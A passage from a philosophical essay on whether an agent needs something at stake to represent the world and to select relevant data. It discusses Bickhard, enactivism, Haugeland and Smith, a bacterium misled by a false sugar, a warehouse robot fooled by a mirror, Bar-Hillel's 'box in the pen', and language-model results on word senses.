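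A candle flame can't do anything different when the wax runs low, but a bacterium can change its behavior when conditions worsen. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles briefly and sets off again. Bickhard calls the bacterium *recursively self-maintenant* because it changes what it does to keep maintaining itself. According to *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, such a system needs a way to tell conditions apart, at least two things it can do, and a switch that connects the conditions to the actions. It also needs parts that change slowly enough to hold this arrangement in place. In living things, metabolism maintains those parts.

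Swimming helps the bacterium only where it leads to more food. By continuing to swim, the bacterium presupposes that it is in such a place, and it may be wrong. This lets Bickhard distinguish the bacterium from the heating controller. A warm room counts as success for the controller because somebody wants a warm room, whereas swimming succeeds or fails by whether it helps the bacterium survive.

A flame needs upkeep to keep burning, so some events clearly help it and others harm it. A sceptic might still say that there is nothing good or bad about a flame going out. In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard says that the world has an "interest" in a system, because things go differently depending on whether the system exists. He does not claim that the system necessarily has an intrinsic interest in its own existence. A boulder that dams a stream also makes a difference, but it does not need upkeep.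 Needing upkeep does not make the flame care about going out, but Bickhard's account does not require a system to care, as long as it can lose something by its errors.

### The false sugar

In the 1960s, the biologist Julius Adler showed that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some substances it cannot use as food. Suppose one such substance, a false sugar, fits the bacterium's sugar receptor. The bacterium starts with ten units of energy and uses one unit a minute to swim, while real sugar would supply three units a minute. As the bacterium swims up a gradient of the false sugar, its receptor responds to the rising concentration, so it keeps swimming towards the source. It gains no energy from the false sugar, so it runs out after ten minutes and dies.

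Bickhard's *Interactivism* separates *contact* from *content*. A receptor provides contact by sorting surroundings into those that set it off and those that do not, but it does not describe either sort. Content comes from what the organism is then prepared to do. On this account, the swimming misrepresents, because it presupposes that swimming here will help, but the docking of the false sugar on the receptor does not. Bickhard discusses a similar case, in which a poison docks on a nerve cell's receptor in place of the proper transmitter, and calls it a functional error at best, not a representational one.

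The bacterium never detected this error because swimming kept strengthening the receptor's signal, just as it would have in real sugar. Bickhard's account contains two standards of success, which usually agree. An action meets the first if it leads to the internal states the system is set for, and the second if it helps maintain the system. In the false sugar, swimming meets the first standard but fails the second, so the bacterium is wrong without being able to detect it.

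A bacterium that also sensed its own energy would do better. Suppose it tumbles whenever its energy store has fallen for three minutes straight, whatever its receptor signals. It abandons its run with seven units of energy left and has a chance of finding real food. If each such failure also weakened the receptor's influence on its swimming, it would gradually stop following the false sugar, which is a simple form of learning. This bacterium detects its errors in Bickhard's sense, though it registers only that swimming is not working. A faulty enzyme could cause the same fall in energy in a pool of real sugar, and the bacterium would then leave a good place.

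Following a gradient is not enough by itself for a system to detect its own errors. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* considers active materials, which are self-propelled but not alive. Some of them follow gradients, avoid obstacles and coordinate in groups. On Bickhard's account, it matters whether the process that follows the gradient sustains itself by doing so.

### The enactive account

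Enactivism reached a similar position from a different starting point. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a network of processes that continually produces its own components, which they called *autopoiesis*, or self-creation. Later enactivists loosened the definition. *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) quotes Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo's version, in which an autonomous system consists of several processes that sustain an identity under *precarious* conditions. Each process depends on at least one of the others and would tend to run down without the network. A cell's membrane, for example, holds in the chemistry that rebuilds it.

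Di Paolo saw that self-production is all or nothing. A slowly starving cell still produces itself, so by that criterion alone it is no different from a thriving one until it dies. In 2005 he therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's capacity to distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive from changes that take it further away, and to act before it reaches those limits. With adaptivity, things can be better or worse for a living system by degrees.

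The philosopher Evan Thompson ties meaning to an organism's need to stay in existence. Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, summarises his view with the example of a bacterium in a sucrose gradient. The sucrose is food to the bacterium, not merely data, because a bacterium that mistakes poison for food may cease to exist. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into requirements for machines in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They argued that connecting sensors to motors in a loop does not give a robot a perspective of its own. To have one, the robot would have to generate its own identity and regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to what it needs to survive.

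Both accounts derive norms from the precarious existence of the system itself, but they differ in several ways:

- **What the system does.** Enactivists look for a network of processes that sustain one another and form a unity. For Bickhard the essential relation is between a system and the outside conditions it depends on, and it need not be a clear unity. He asks how many individuals there are in a patch of crabgrass that spreads by runners, some of them alive, some dead and some decaying. There may be no answer, but the crabgrass is alive.
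- **How change enters.** Di Paolo had to add adaptivity to a definition that did not contain it. Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance already includes changing what one does, and he calls the enactivist addition ad hoc.
- **Representation.** Many enactivists reject internal representations. Bickhard accepts their criticisms of codes but thinks they have overlooked his alternative, in which an anticipation is true or false.
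- **The origin of norms.** Bickhard complains that "precarious" and "dangerous" are an observer's evaluations, which enactivists apply without explaining how anything comes to be dangerous for the cell.

An enactivist could make the last complaint against the rival who raised it. Thermodynamics explains why a flame needs wax, but an observer still has to pick out the flame, rather than the candle or the room, as the thing that is doing well or badly. A cell seems not to need an observer to pick it out, because it builds its own boundary.

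The two accounts differ on the case of the false sugar. The simple bacterium responds to its receptor and not to its own condition, so on a strict reading it lacks adaptivity, although Bickhard would credit it with a minimal representation. The bacterium that senses its energy satisfies both accounts. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) point out that if single cells already have cognitive capacities, enactivists need to explain what brains and nervous systems add. Bickhard has a partial explanation. Conditions trigger what a bacterium does, whereas a frog that sees two flies, a worm and the shadow of a hawk has to keep track of several possible actions and select one.

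### Machines with something to keep up

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines needs in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the regulation of a body's internal states within limits compatible with life. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these were. They suggested building soft robots that could sense damage to their bodies and would try to preserve themselves. They hoped these robots would have an equivalent of feeling, which aboutness does not require.

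Three years later Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a related idea in software, in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). Their homeostatic neural network sorted pictures of handwritten digits or clothing into ten classes. Its inputs and classifications could excite or inhibit its artificial neurons, which altered their learning rate, the amount by which each new example changes the network. Its classifications thus affected its own ability to learn. They kept changing which labels went with which pictures, so the network had to unlearn what it had learned. The homeostatic networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

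This result shows that tying a network's learning rate to its own classifications can help it in a changing environment, but it leaves open what the network's states are about. An engineer might get a similar gain from a rule that raised the learning rate whenever accuracy dropped, and nobody would say that the rule had given the digits a meaning. It is also doubtful that the network needed anything. It is more like Bickhard's atom than his flame, because if its learning rate fell to zero, it would go on classifying digits in the same way for as long as anyone kept the file.

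In a March 2026 paper, Ishita argues in the opposite direction, from poor performance to missing stakes. The paper proposes that robust general intelligence may require "ontic grounding", in which a system's errors of representation affect whether it persists or achieves its goals. Part of the evidence was that language models had reached a plateau on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. That evidence is now out of date. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, but models released since then have scored far higher, still without a metabolism.

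A defender of self-maintenance can accept this, because if content depends on what happens to a system when it is wrong, neither a high score nor a low one proves whether a model has content. But the defender must then give up the promise that machines with needs will be more capable, which is much of the idea's appeal to engineers. Ishita's definition has a separate problem. Because it includes the words "or goal achievement", it covers any chess program that loses a game by misjudging a position.

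### How much a need can settle

The simple bacterium's state might mean "sugar", "food" or "something that sets off this receptor". The bacterium's need to stay in existence rules out the last meaning, because the false sugar sets off the receptor without feeding the bacterium. This is progress on the disjunction problem, because the bacterium could never be wrong if its state had that meaning.

The need gives no basis for choosing between the other two, for the same reason that the robot's need for current could not make its marker mean "charger" in particular. Bickhard accepts this consequence. He says that when a frog sees a fly, its state is about the chance to flick its tongue and eat, not about flies. If the frog flicks at a tossed pebble, it was wrong about the chance to eat. A similar account would apply to Haugeland's butterfly bird, since when it eats the orange butterfly, it presumably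 presupposes that eating here will do it good.

In Bickhard's account, creatures come to represent objects through connections between possible actions. A child can turn a toy block over, chew it, drop it or look at its back, and can get from any of these actions to the others. The child can still get back to all of them after leaving the room or putting the block in the toy box, but not after the block has burned. For an infant, Bickhard says, the block is no more than this stable pattern of possible actions. The pattern is much more specific than a need, and a picture of a block fails to fit it as soon as the child tries to chew the picture.

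But suppose a parent loses the block and replaces it overnight with one exactly like it. Everything the child could do with the old block works with the new one, and no need goes unmet. Yet a child old enough to think "this is my block from yesterday" is wrong. Haugeland's observer in the snow could make sense of this mistake, because the observer's standards connected "it has been the same animal all along" with other findings. Bickhard could add further possible actions, such as asking the parent, but the child's thought would still be false if the parent had forgotten. Needs and actions seem to explain how a creature can be wrong about what its surroundings offer, but they don't explain as easily how it can be wrong about which thing it is dealing with.

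### Death and the battery gauge

The simple bacterium dies of its mistake, so it cannot use its death to detect the error. Its death may affect later generations if bacteria whose receptors ignore the false sugar leave more descendants. But that is natural selection, and Bickhard has denied that a history of selection gives states their content.

Defenders of both accounts therefore have to look for an earlier signal, such as falling energy, but then it is unclear what mortality contributes. An artificial bacterium could sense its energy and tumble under the same conditions as the living one, but stop at zero and start again when someone refills it. It would register the same failures at the same moments. If detecting error were all that mattered, the living bacterium's mortality would make no difference.

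The best answer on this view seems to be that mortality sets the standard for error and the signal detects failures to meet it. Low energy is bad for a living bacterium because it brings the bacterium closer to death, so the signal indicates failure and not just change. This also means the signal can be wrong, since a creature may sense that it is starving when it is not.

If a robot's battery gauge sticks at full, the robot does not charge when it needs to, and if the gauge sticks at empty, the robot sits at a charger with a full battery. So the gauge does not create the need for charge, and adding a gauge to a machine does not give the machine anything to lose. But if the gauge represents the need, explaining content by needs looks circular, because we would first have to explain what makes the gauge's reading about the battery.

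Bickhard can avoid the circle by treating the gauge as he treats the receptor. A low reading is only a switch that sends the robot to a charger. When the gauge is stuck, the mistake lies in the action that follows, which presupposes that charging will help. Hunger works much like the gauge, since people can feel hungry after a large meal or lose their appetite while they waste away. Because animals rely on gauges too, the difference between an animal and a robot must be that only the animal has a need.

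### What the charger robot has to lose

By the standard of *Robots and Representations*, the warehouse robot already represents its surroundings. Bickhard writes there that moderately complex robots naturally have representation "for the robot", and he does not require that they maintain themselves. The warehouse robot's marker makes a docking routine available, and that routine should end with current flowing. The marker would therefore mean something like "docking here ends with current", which is false at the white bin, where no current flows, but would be true at any socket that fitted.

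His later account is harder for the robot to satisfy, because its frame, motors and stored program are stable in the way an atom is. A false marker wastes a night's work but doesn't threaten the robot's existence.

However, Bickhard's example of self-maintenance is a flame, which is a process, and the robot contains a process too. Suppose the robot keeps its map only in ordinary computer main memory, which loses its contents unless circuits refresh them many times a second. The map and the running program are lost if the battery dies, so the robot keeps them in existence by driving to a charger. It also changes its activity as its charge falls. This looks very much like recursive self-maintenance, and Bickhard explicitly says that self-maintenance has nothing directly to do with producing components. He might object that the robot does not maintain its chips and motors as a cell maintains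 its working parts. That objection would move him towards the enactivists, for whom self-production came first.

The looser enactive definition does not clearly exclude the robot either. The program runs only if the battery has charge, the battery has charge only if the robot drives to chargers, and the robot drives only if the program runs. Each process depends on another in the set and would stop without the rest. An enactivist can exclude the robot only by requiring that a system build and repair its own body, which is close to requiring that it be alive.

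It would be strange if the choice of memory chip decided whether a robot's map was about anything. Two robots could sweep the same aisles, make the same mistakes at the same bins and correct them in the same way. Yet only the one with volatile memory, which is lost when the power fails, would have a map that was wrong in its own right. Bickhard could accept this because the robots, unlike his two lions, differ physically now. But this difference doesn't affect what either robot does until the power fails.

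## How an agent's commitments and needs decide which perceptual data are relevant

It is hard to see why aboutness should depend on having something at stake unless the stakes change what an agent does. They might change what it attends to. People and animals sense and know far more than they can use, yet they usually pick out what bears on the matter at hand without checking the rest. How they do this is the relevance problem, and some philosophers think only an agent with something at stake can solve it.

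### The box in the pen

The standard example comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first professional machine translation researchers. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" can mean only a writing pen or a playpen. Any reader of English picks the playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no program, "existing or imaginable", could do the same. When colleagues suggested storing the necessary facts in the machine, he answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical".

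Haugeland explains in his interview with Pagondiotis that storing the sizes of boxes and pens is easy, but determining that size is what matters in a sentence about a box in a pen is hard. Suppose a machine stores twenty facts about each thing a text mentions, such as its weight, its price and who usually owns one. No single fact settles what "pen" means, so the machine tries every combination of one fact about boxes, one about fountain pens and one about playpens, which makes 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 combinations. Haugeland then adds a sentence before the one about the box: "They never found the microfilm." Now the box may be tiny, and a spy may have hidden it in a fountain pen. Each additional thing the text mentions multiplies the number of combinations by twenty.

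| Things in the text | Combinations | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 4 | 160,000 | about a sixth of a second |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | about 4 months |
| 11 | about 205 trillion | about 6½ years |

It is easy to think of shortcuts, but also easy to find sentences where they fail. A machine could compare sizes whenever a sentence contains the word "in", but this would not help with "The ink was in the pen", because ink fits in both a writing pen and an enclosure. It could also look for related words nearby, but Bar-Hillel points out that a rule linking "inkstand" to writing pens gives the right answer for "The pen was in the inkstand" and the wrong one for "The inkstand was in the pen". He adds that nobody could list everything a person knows. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains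 fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

The relevance problem is the broad form of what AI researchers call the frame problem. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original, narrow form, which was how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. If a robot moves a box, the walls keep their colour, but a program that reasons in formal logic cannot assume this unless something in it allows the inference. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, recounts how Dennett turned this into a question about common sense with a story about a robot and a bomb. In one version, the robot knows that it should ignore whatever is irrelevant, but it is still working through the things to ignore when the bomb goes off.

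The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it was a mistake for such a robot to start by collecting neutral facts and then try to work out which of them matter, whereas people hardly ever encounter neutral facts. A person carrying a heavy box sees a kerb as something to step over, and a tired person sees it as a place to sit. Dreyfus held that only a being with a body and concerns of its own can perceive things this way. This would explain why people do not have to search for what is relevant, but not how their concerns make the kerb relevant rather than its colour.

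### Conflict with a standard

Haugeland's account of error implies that an agent's skills and the standards it upholds together decide which perceptual data are relevant. The agent attends to whatever could fall in the excluded zone, which contains what its skills could find but its standards rule out. For the observer in the snow, the prints mattered because a second trail would have allowed a cow to replace the deer. The colour of the fence was irrelevant because it could not have conflicted with anything. Likewise, a physicist watches the instruments whose readings the theory restricts.

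Conflicts often involve more than two findings. Even under the standard that deer do not turn into cows, the observer's sightings of a deer and a cow conflicted only because there was also reason to think that they were one animal. Someone with fifty findings would have 19,600 groups of three to check and 230,300 groups of four, so the number of combinations explodes again. A practised observer notices that something is wrong without checking the groups. Haugeland would count this as a constitutive skill, but calling it that does not explain how it works. He tells Pagondiotis that symbolic AI neglected skilful perception because nobody had a serious idea of how to build it, and that this failure was ultimately more telling than the explosion of combinations.

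### Smith on registration and judgment

Smith thinks the difficulty begins earlier, because the world does not come already divided into deer, boxes and pens. The number of islands off a rocky coast, for example, depends on how large an outcrop has to be to count as one. Smith gives this example in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, in a passage quoted in Lucy Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). He insists that the extra detail is in the world and not just in people's experience of it. He uses the term "registration" for taking all this detail to consist of particular objects, properties and situations. He thinks that agents register the world in ways that support their projects; a harbour pilot, for example, has to count rocks that a postman can leave out.

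Much of the selection of relevant data therefore happens before inference begins, and symbolic AI left that selection to people. Elliott Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the danger with a program that might recommend boiling water to treat an infected kidney. The program had no information about the patient, and the water would kill the patient along with the infection.

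Networks that learn from pixels do not need a ready-made list of objects, and Smith thinks they capture much more of the world's detail. He still classes what they do as *reckoning*. They manipulate representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but they cannot hold those representations to account. They lack *judgment*. An agent with judgment can tell appearance from reality, and it defers to the world by giving up its registration when the two disagree. It also has to care. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his requirement that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". Smith adds that the agent has to take itself to be a knower, and he wants "judgment" to keep its everyday sense of prudence and wisdom.

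On this view, an agent solves the relevance problem in a loop. It registers its surroundings in a way that suits its projects, and as long as this works, it can ignore whatever the registration leaves out. When the registration fails, anything that reveals the failure becomes relevant, and the agent registers the situation afresh.

Smith does not think that close contact with the surroundings is enough for this, and he gives the example of a USB stick. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to that one. Smith's complaint is that the computer has no way to treat the two situations as different, not that it made a mistake, since a person might have been fooled too. Its instruction concerns "the stick in slot A", and the trickster's stick fits this description as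 well as the owner's did.

The signals that reach the computer through the slot may be exactly alike for both sticks at the moment of copying, so present causal contact cannot make the computer's state about the owner's stick rather than about whatever is in the slot. To be about the owner's stick, the state would have to depend on something else, such as where the stick came from. Smith thinks that representation is for going beyond present contact in this way, and that social practices help hold people accountable to things they are not in contact with.

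The story is a good argument against the view that a robot's states are about things simply because it interacts with them, but it is less convincing about computers. An ordinary computer could record the stick's serial number, or log the moment when the slot was briefly empty, and refuse to copy the file. The trickster could forge the number, but a good enough forgery would fool the owner too. Smith can reply that the owner would still have meant the original stick. This seems right, but he then has to explain what about the owner makes it true. If the explanation is memory, a computer can have that too. If it is that the owner cares which stick it is, the story has not shown that caring is necessary.

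Keer's related complaint is that she cannot tell when Smith is sketching a specific mechanism and when he is leaving a placeholder for a future theory. The writer David Chapman replied to her that Smith's main point may be that nobody clearly understands what caring about the world would be. Hauser objects that Smith says little about people who lack judgment, though racists classified people badly long before algorithms did. Hauser also points out that algorithms now create some of the facts to which an agent should defer, such as the credit score a lender uses to assess an applicant.

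The most serious gap for relevance is that an agent is supposed to revise its registration when the registration fails, but the evidence of failure may lie in what the registration left out. For example, the kidney program could have deferred to every fact it had and still boiled the kidney.

### Needs and skills

On the self-maintenance accounts, the agent's own condition determines which signals are relevant. A signal from outside or inside the agent is relevant if it bears on whether the agent continues to exist. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described how a tick responds to only a few signals and is unaffected by the rest of the wood around it. It hangs on a branch until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. If it lands on fur, it runs about until it feels warmth, and then it burrows.

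Survival needs can determine which perceptual data are relevant to a tick because a tick needs so little. They explain relevance poorly for Bar-Hillel's reader, whose survival does not depend on where a toy box is, and for a creature that can learn, since almost anything might turn out to affect its survival. Hunger makes food matter to a fox, but the fox needs experience to connect the sound of a bin lid with food.

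Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld try to cover these cases by adding skills and a wider range of concerns. They start from affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer a creature with the right abilities. A bicycle affords riding, but a girl who has not yet learned to ride cannot act on that possibility, even if she knows what bicycles are for. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (2015), they distinguish the *landscape* of affordances, everything that creatures of a certain kind could do in a place, from the *field* of affordances, those that stand out for one individual now.

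A rabbit nibbling a carrot is surrounded by many other things, including a bush and a hole. When something rustles in the bush, the hole suddenly attracts it more than the carrot does, though the rabbit stays ready to go back to eating. Kiverstein and Rietveld explain the shift by a tendency towards what they call an optimal grip. A living thing is always somewhat out of balance with its surroundings and is drawn to whatever would reduce the imbalance. Survival is only one source of imbalance. An architect may feel that a door is slightly too small, and people in science and law care about getting things right.

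They use this to argue against Haugeland's view that animals have no standards of their own. A weaver bird can knot its nest well or badly, and it adjusts when the materials aren't holding. Nobody else gives the bird this standard. Haugeland would probably say that the bird is only performing properly. But it is hard to call the standard a matter of agreement, since a loose knot comes undone whatever other birds do.

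The rustle changes the rabbit's field because it may come from a predator, but many other sounds change nothing. The rabbit's tendency towards a better grip explains why it moves once the rustle has unsettled it, but leaves the relevance problem unsolved because it doesn't explain why this sound unsettles the rabbit and the others don't.

### Why selection may resist formal rules

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke calls the process of picking out what matters *relevance realization*. In his earlier work, an agent divides limited resources among competing goals and balances opposing strategies, such as exploring new places and exploiting familiar ones. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including Vervaeke, object that this account takes the agent's goals for granted and still describes an algorithm.

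Their own account begins with the organism's need to keep producing itself, which gives it a goal that nobody else set. Its goals, the actions available to it and the affordances around it then shape one another. Hunger makes the affordances of a berry bush relevant, picking the berries changes those affordances, and this makes another goal more pressing. At each moment the organism settles on one goal, one course of action and the few affordances that serve them. Their account includes no rule for how it settles on these, because they think no complete rule exists.

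Bar-Hillel's sentence can illustrate their reasons. To find the meaning of "pen" by search, a machine needs a set of facts that includes facts about boxes and excludes facts about Tuesdays. If the machine also chooses this set by search, it needs a set of possible sets, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't solve this, because "compare the sizes" is useful only to a machine that has already recognised that size matters. Nor could anyone list all the candidates in advance, because relevant things have no feature in common, just as no single trait makes animals fit in every environment.

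This is a strong argument that selection cannot always depend on a further search, but it does not show that only organisms can stop the regress. A bacterium stops it with a habit, which Jaeger and colleagues trace to trial and error over countless generations, and a machine could have habits too. They reply that a programmer always supplies a machine's frame, at least indirectly. But the regress argument does not depend on where a frame comes from, so this reply needs support from their claim that only a mortal thing has goals of its own.

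They also say, by analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that algorithms can imitate parts of relevance realization but never capture all of it. The analogy makes the claim hard to test because it does not identify any particular task that a machine could never do. A machine could resolve every ambiguous sentence anyone had thought of and still not capture all of relevance realization.

Jaeger and colleagues disagree with Bickhard about where error begins. They think a bacterium already picks out what is relevant to it but is too simple to have a wrong model of the world. It can fail to find food at the top of a sugar gradient without being mistaken about anything. If that is right, things can matter to an agent before any of its states are about the world.

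### A charger in a mirror

Suppose someone fixes a mirrored panel to a wall of the warehouse. The sweeping robot stops three metres in front of it with a tenth of its charge left. A charger stands one metre behind the robot and slightly to one side, so its reflection appears seven metres ahead. Among hundreds of other findings, the robot has these:

- its camera shows a charger seven metres ahead;
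- its depth sensor also gives seven metres, because the light has come by way of the mirror;
- its map shows a wall three metres ahead;
- six metres ahead there is another robot, which moves whenever it does;
- the lettering on the charger runs backwards.

If the robot upheld the standard that nothing is visible through a wall, it would pick out the findings from the camera, the depth sensor and the map, because they cannot all be right. Haugeland's procedure works well up to this point. But if the robot then rejected as few findings as possible, it would reject the wall, since two findings favour the charger and only one favours the wall. To get the right answer, it would have to realise that the camera and the depth sensor depend on the same misleading light, or notice the lettering or the robot that copies its movements. Upholding the standard about walls would not lead it to any of this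 evidence.

Smith's account becomes useful when the robot drives forward and bumps into the panel. A robot that could only reckon might add an obstacle to its map and look for a way around it to the charger. A robot that deferred to the world would stop registering a charger ahead and register a reflection instead. It can do this only if it has or can form the concept of a reflection, which deference does not supply.

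The low battery makes chargers relevant and dust irrelevant, as the self-maintenance accounts would predict. It also makes the reflection relevant, and the robot's need favours driving into the mirror more strongly as the battery drains. Experience would help. A robot that had the kind of skill Kiverstein and Rietveld describe, and had often worked near shiny surfaces, would be ready to turn round as well as to drive on. Jaeger and colleagues would warn the engineers against fixing the problem with a list, because after mirrors come glass doors, wet floors and video screens, and the list would never be complete. They are probably right about lists, but the robot still has to respond to the reflection somehow.

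Machines do find such scenes difficult. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,011 images of scenes with mirrors and other reflecting surfaces and wrote 14,140 questions about them. Some questions were very close to the robot's, such as whether an object was within reach or which way to move next. The ten vision-language models they tested, which take both pictures and text, often mistook reflections for real objects. Adding depth data did not consistently help, and it made the models much worse at judging the risk of a collision. The researchers had marked the edges of every reflecting surface for the models, so the models failed to use the most relevant fact even though they did not have to find it themselves.

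In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and Lepri (2026) placed agents in a simulated room where each had to learn a hidden feature of its own body from its reflection and then choose the matching target. The stronger models could act on what they saw, while weaker ones often looked in the mirror and mistook the reflection for someone else. How a model talked about itself did not reliably show whether it could use the mirror. There is no evidence that a mistake would have harmed the stronger models more than the weaker ones.

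### Whether an agent must first see what is at stake

A need or a commitment can guide an agent's attention only if the agent can already tell what is relevant to it. A low battery can direct a robot's attention to things that look like chargers only if the robot can already pick them out. When a bush rustles, a rabbit's life is at stake, but this can make the rabbit run only if the rustle already affects it differently from the wind. If telling what is relevant to the stakes means perceiving it as a threat or an opportunity, stakes cannot explain how perception comes to be about anything, because they can guide the agent only if its perception is already about something.

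The self-maintenance accounts can explain the rabbit's response well without assuming that it perceives its life as being at stake. Over many generations, rabbits that ignored rustling bushes left fewer descendants, so later rabbits inherited the tendency to run for their holes at the sound. A rabbit may also learn such a response within its own life, after a narrow escape.

However, a habit of attention can persist after the stakes that shaped it are gone. A pet rabbit in a tenth-floor flat still freezes when a newspaper rustles, just as it would in a field, although no fox can reach it. If stakes explain selection in this way, an agent needs a past in which mistakes had consequences, but it is doubtful that it needs anything to lose now.

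This answer helps Haugeland and Smith less, because both require the agent to care whether it has things right, and an agent cannot care about the animal in the field without already picking it out. Haugeland's best reply to this kind of circularity was that commitment and the ability to think about objects develop together. But if they do, the agent does not first have the concern and then use it to select the relevant data.

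### Language models and the pen

Machines can now interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence. Mark Dominus, in *Language models imply world models* (2026), put it to Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Claude took "pen" to mean a playpen or an animal pen, because a box would not fit inside a writing pen. Dominus notes that the example may have been in Claude's training data, so he made up another. He asked about "suit" in "what suit was the king", and Claude chose the playing-card sense. When he changed "suit" to "color", it suggested a chess piece. When he added that the sentence was a translation from German, it favoured cards again, because German card players use their word for colour to mean a suit. Dominus thought some of Claude's remarks on grammar were wrong, but Claude identified the relevant fact each time.

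Larger tests give similar results. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, gave models sentences containing an ambiguous word and a list of dictionary definitions. The best models did about as well as specialised programs, but on a sample where a human expert scored 91.25, GPT-4o scored 82.5. Newer models do better. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had three lexicographers recheck answers in the standard test that looked wrong, and on the corrected version the best model chose the right sense 95.6% of the time. On the hardest items, where the lexicographers often disagreed, the best models still scored below the experts when the dictionary drew very fine distinctions, and roughly level with them when it merged closely related senses.

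One item from the test requires the kind of selection that Bar-Hillel had in mind. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the word "study" could mean an investigation or a written document. The next sentence mentions "the report", which shows that it means the document. All three leading models that Philippov and colleagues compared on this item chose that meaning, as the lexicographers did.

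These tests supply the possible meanings, but so did Bar-Hillel, so they are a fair response to his challenge. They do not show whether a model would notice something relevant that nobody had listed. Oka's test of the frame problem does not show this either, because Oka had already reduced the city to ten facts. Models had to direct a visitor to a library and say which of those facts affected the route. The facts included an apartment building about to collapse and some mimosa in bloom, and several commercial models scored consistently well. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that language models make errors that closely match the frame problem and its relatives when they reason about the effects of actions, which requires keeping track of what changes and what does not. The models in that study are now more than a year old.

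A language model that picks the wrong sense of "pen" does not starve or have to give up a practice, and there is no evidence that it minds. If it can still select what is relevant about as well as an expert, then an agent does not need to have anything at stake when it selects, at least in language. Bar-Hillel's prediction was wrong, and the failure of symbolic AI, which Haugeland called dismal, was a failure of one method.

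Smith's defenders can accept this, because he never denied that reckoning could be powerful. On their view, a system can choose the right pen without it mattering to the system which pen it was. Mitchell thinks chatbots have no self that could have anything at stake. She adds that language models get the world ready-made from human writing. People with bodies and concerns wrote about toy boxes and playpens because such things mattered to them, and the models learned from that writing. The models' sense of what is relevant would then be borrowed from people, much as the meaning of a printed word is.

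People also borrow their sense of what is relevant, so borrowing cannot be the whole objection. A child learns from adults what to look out for on a road, and most readers of Bar-Hillel's sentence have never tried to put a box in a fountain pen. Stakes were supposed to explain how an agent finds the relevant facts, and a machine without them was supposed to fail. If the reply is right and a machine can succeed by borrowing, the relevance problem is no longer a reason to require stakes, and the requirement has to rest on other arguments.

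Suppose a translator working on a medicine leaflet notices that the dose for a child is ten times the dose for an adult and, without being asked, calls the manufacturer. This is a clear case of judgment. A language model might flag the same line. Smith could still say that the translator was worried about the child and the model was not, but they would not differ in which facts they picked out.

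## Whether training and reward count as consequences for the machine

A language model that flags a wrong dose has nothing to lose at that moment, but it acquired the ability through an enormous number of corrections in training. It may be like a pet rabbit in a flat, whose ancestors suffered for their mistakes although it no longer does. Some theories use learning or selection to explain how a state can be about something, and on these theories a history of correction could be enough for the model's states to be about the world.

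### How a learned state can be wrong

According to Fred Dretske, a state indicates a condition if it occurs only when that condition holds. Smoke indicates fire, for example, where nothing else produces smoke. An indicator therefore cannot be false. It becomes a representation when, through learning, it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. It then has the function of indicating that condition, and it can misrepresent by failing to perform that function.

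Suppose a young bird, unlike the one in Haugeland's example, has to learn which butterflies to avoid. Yellow wings produce a state in its brain. Every yellow butterfly in its valley is poisonous, so the state indicates poison as well as colour. The bird eats one and gets sick, and from then on the state makes it turn away. The poison caused the sickness, and the sickness explains why the state now has this effect, which is a reason to say that the state's function is to indicate poison. If a harmless yellow butterfly later flies into the valley and the bird turns away, the state has misrepresented that butterfly as poisonous.

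Fodor objected that whether turning away is an error depends on when the learning stopped. If the harmless butterfly had arrived during the first week, the state would never have indicated poison, and turning away would not have been an error. An animal may go on learning all its life, so any line between learning and later use looks arbitrary.

Ruth Millikan's theory covers evolution as well as learning. A thing's proper function is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is their function. A thing can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs, even though most never reach one.

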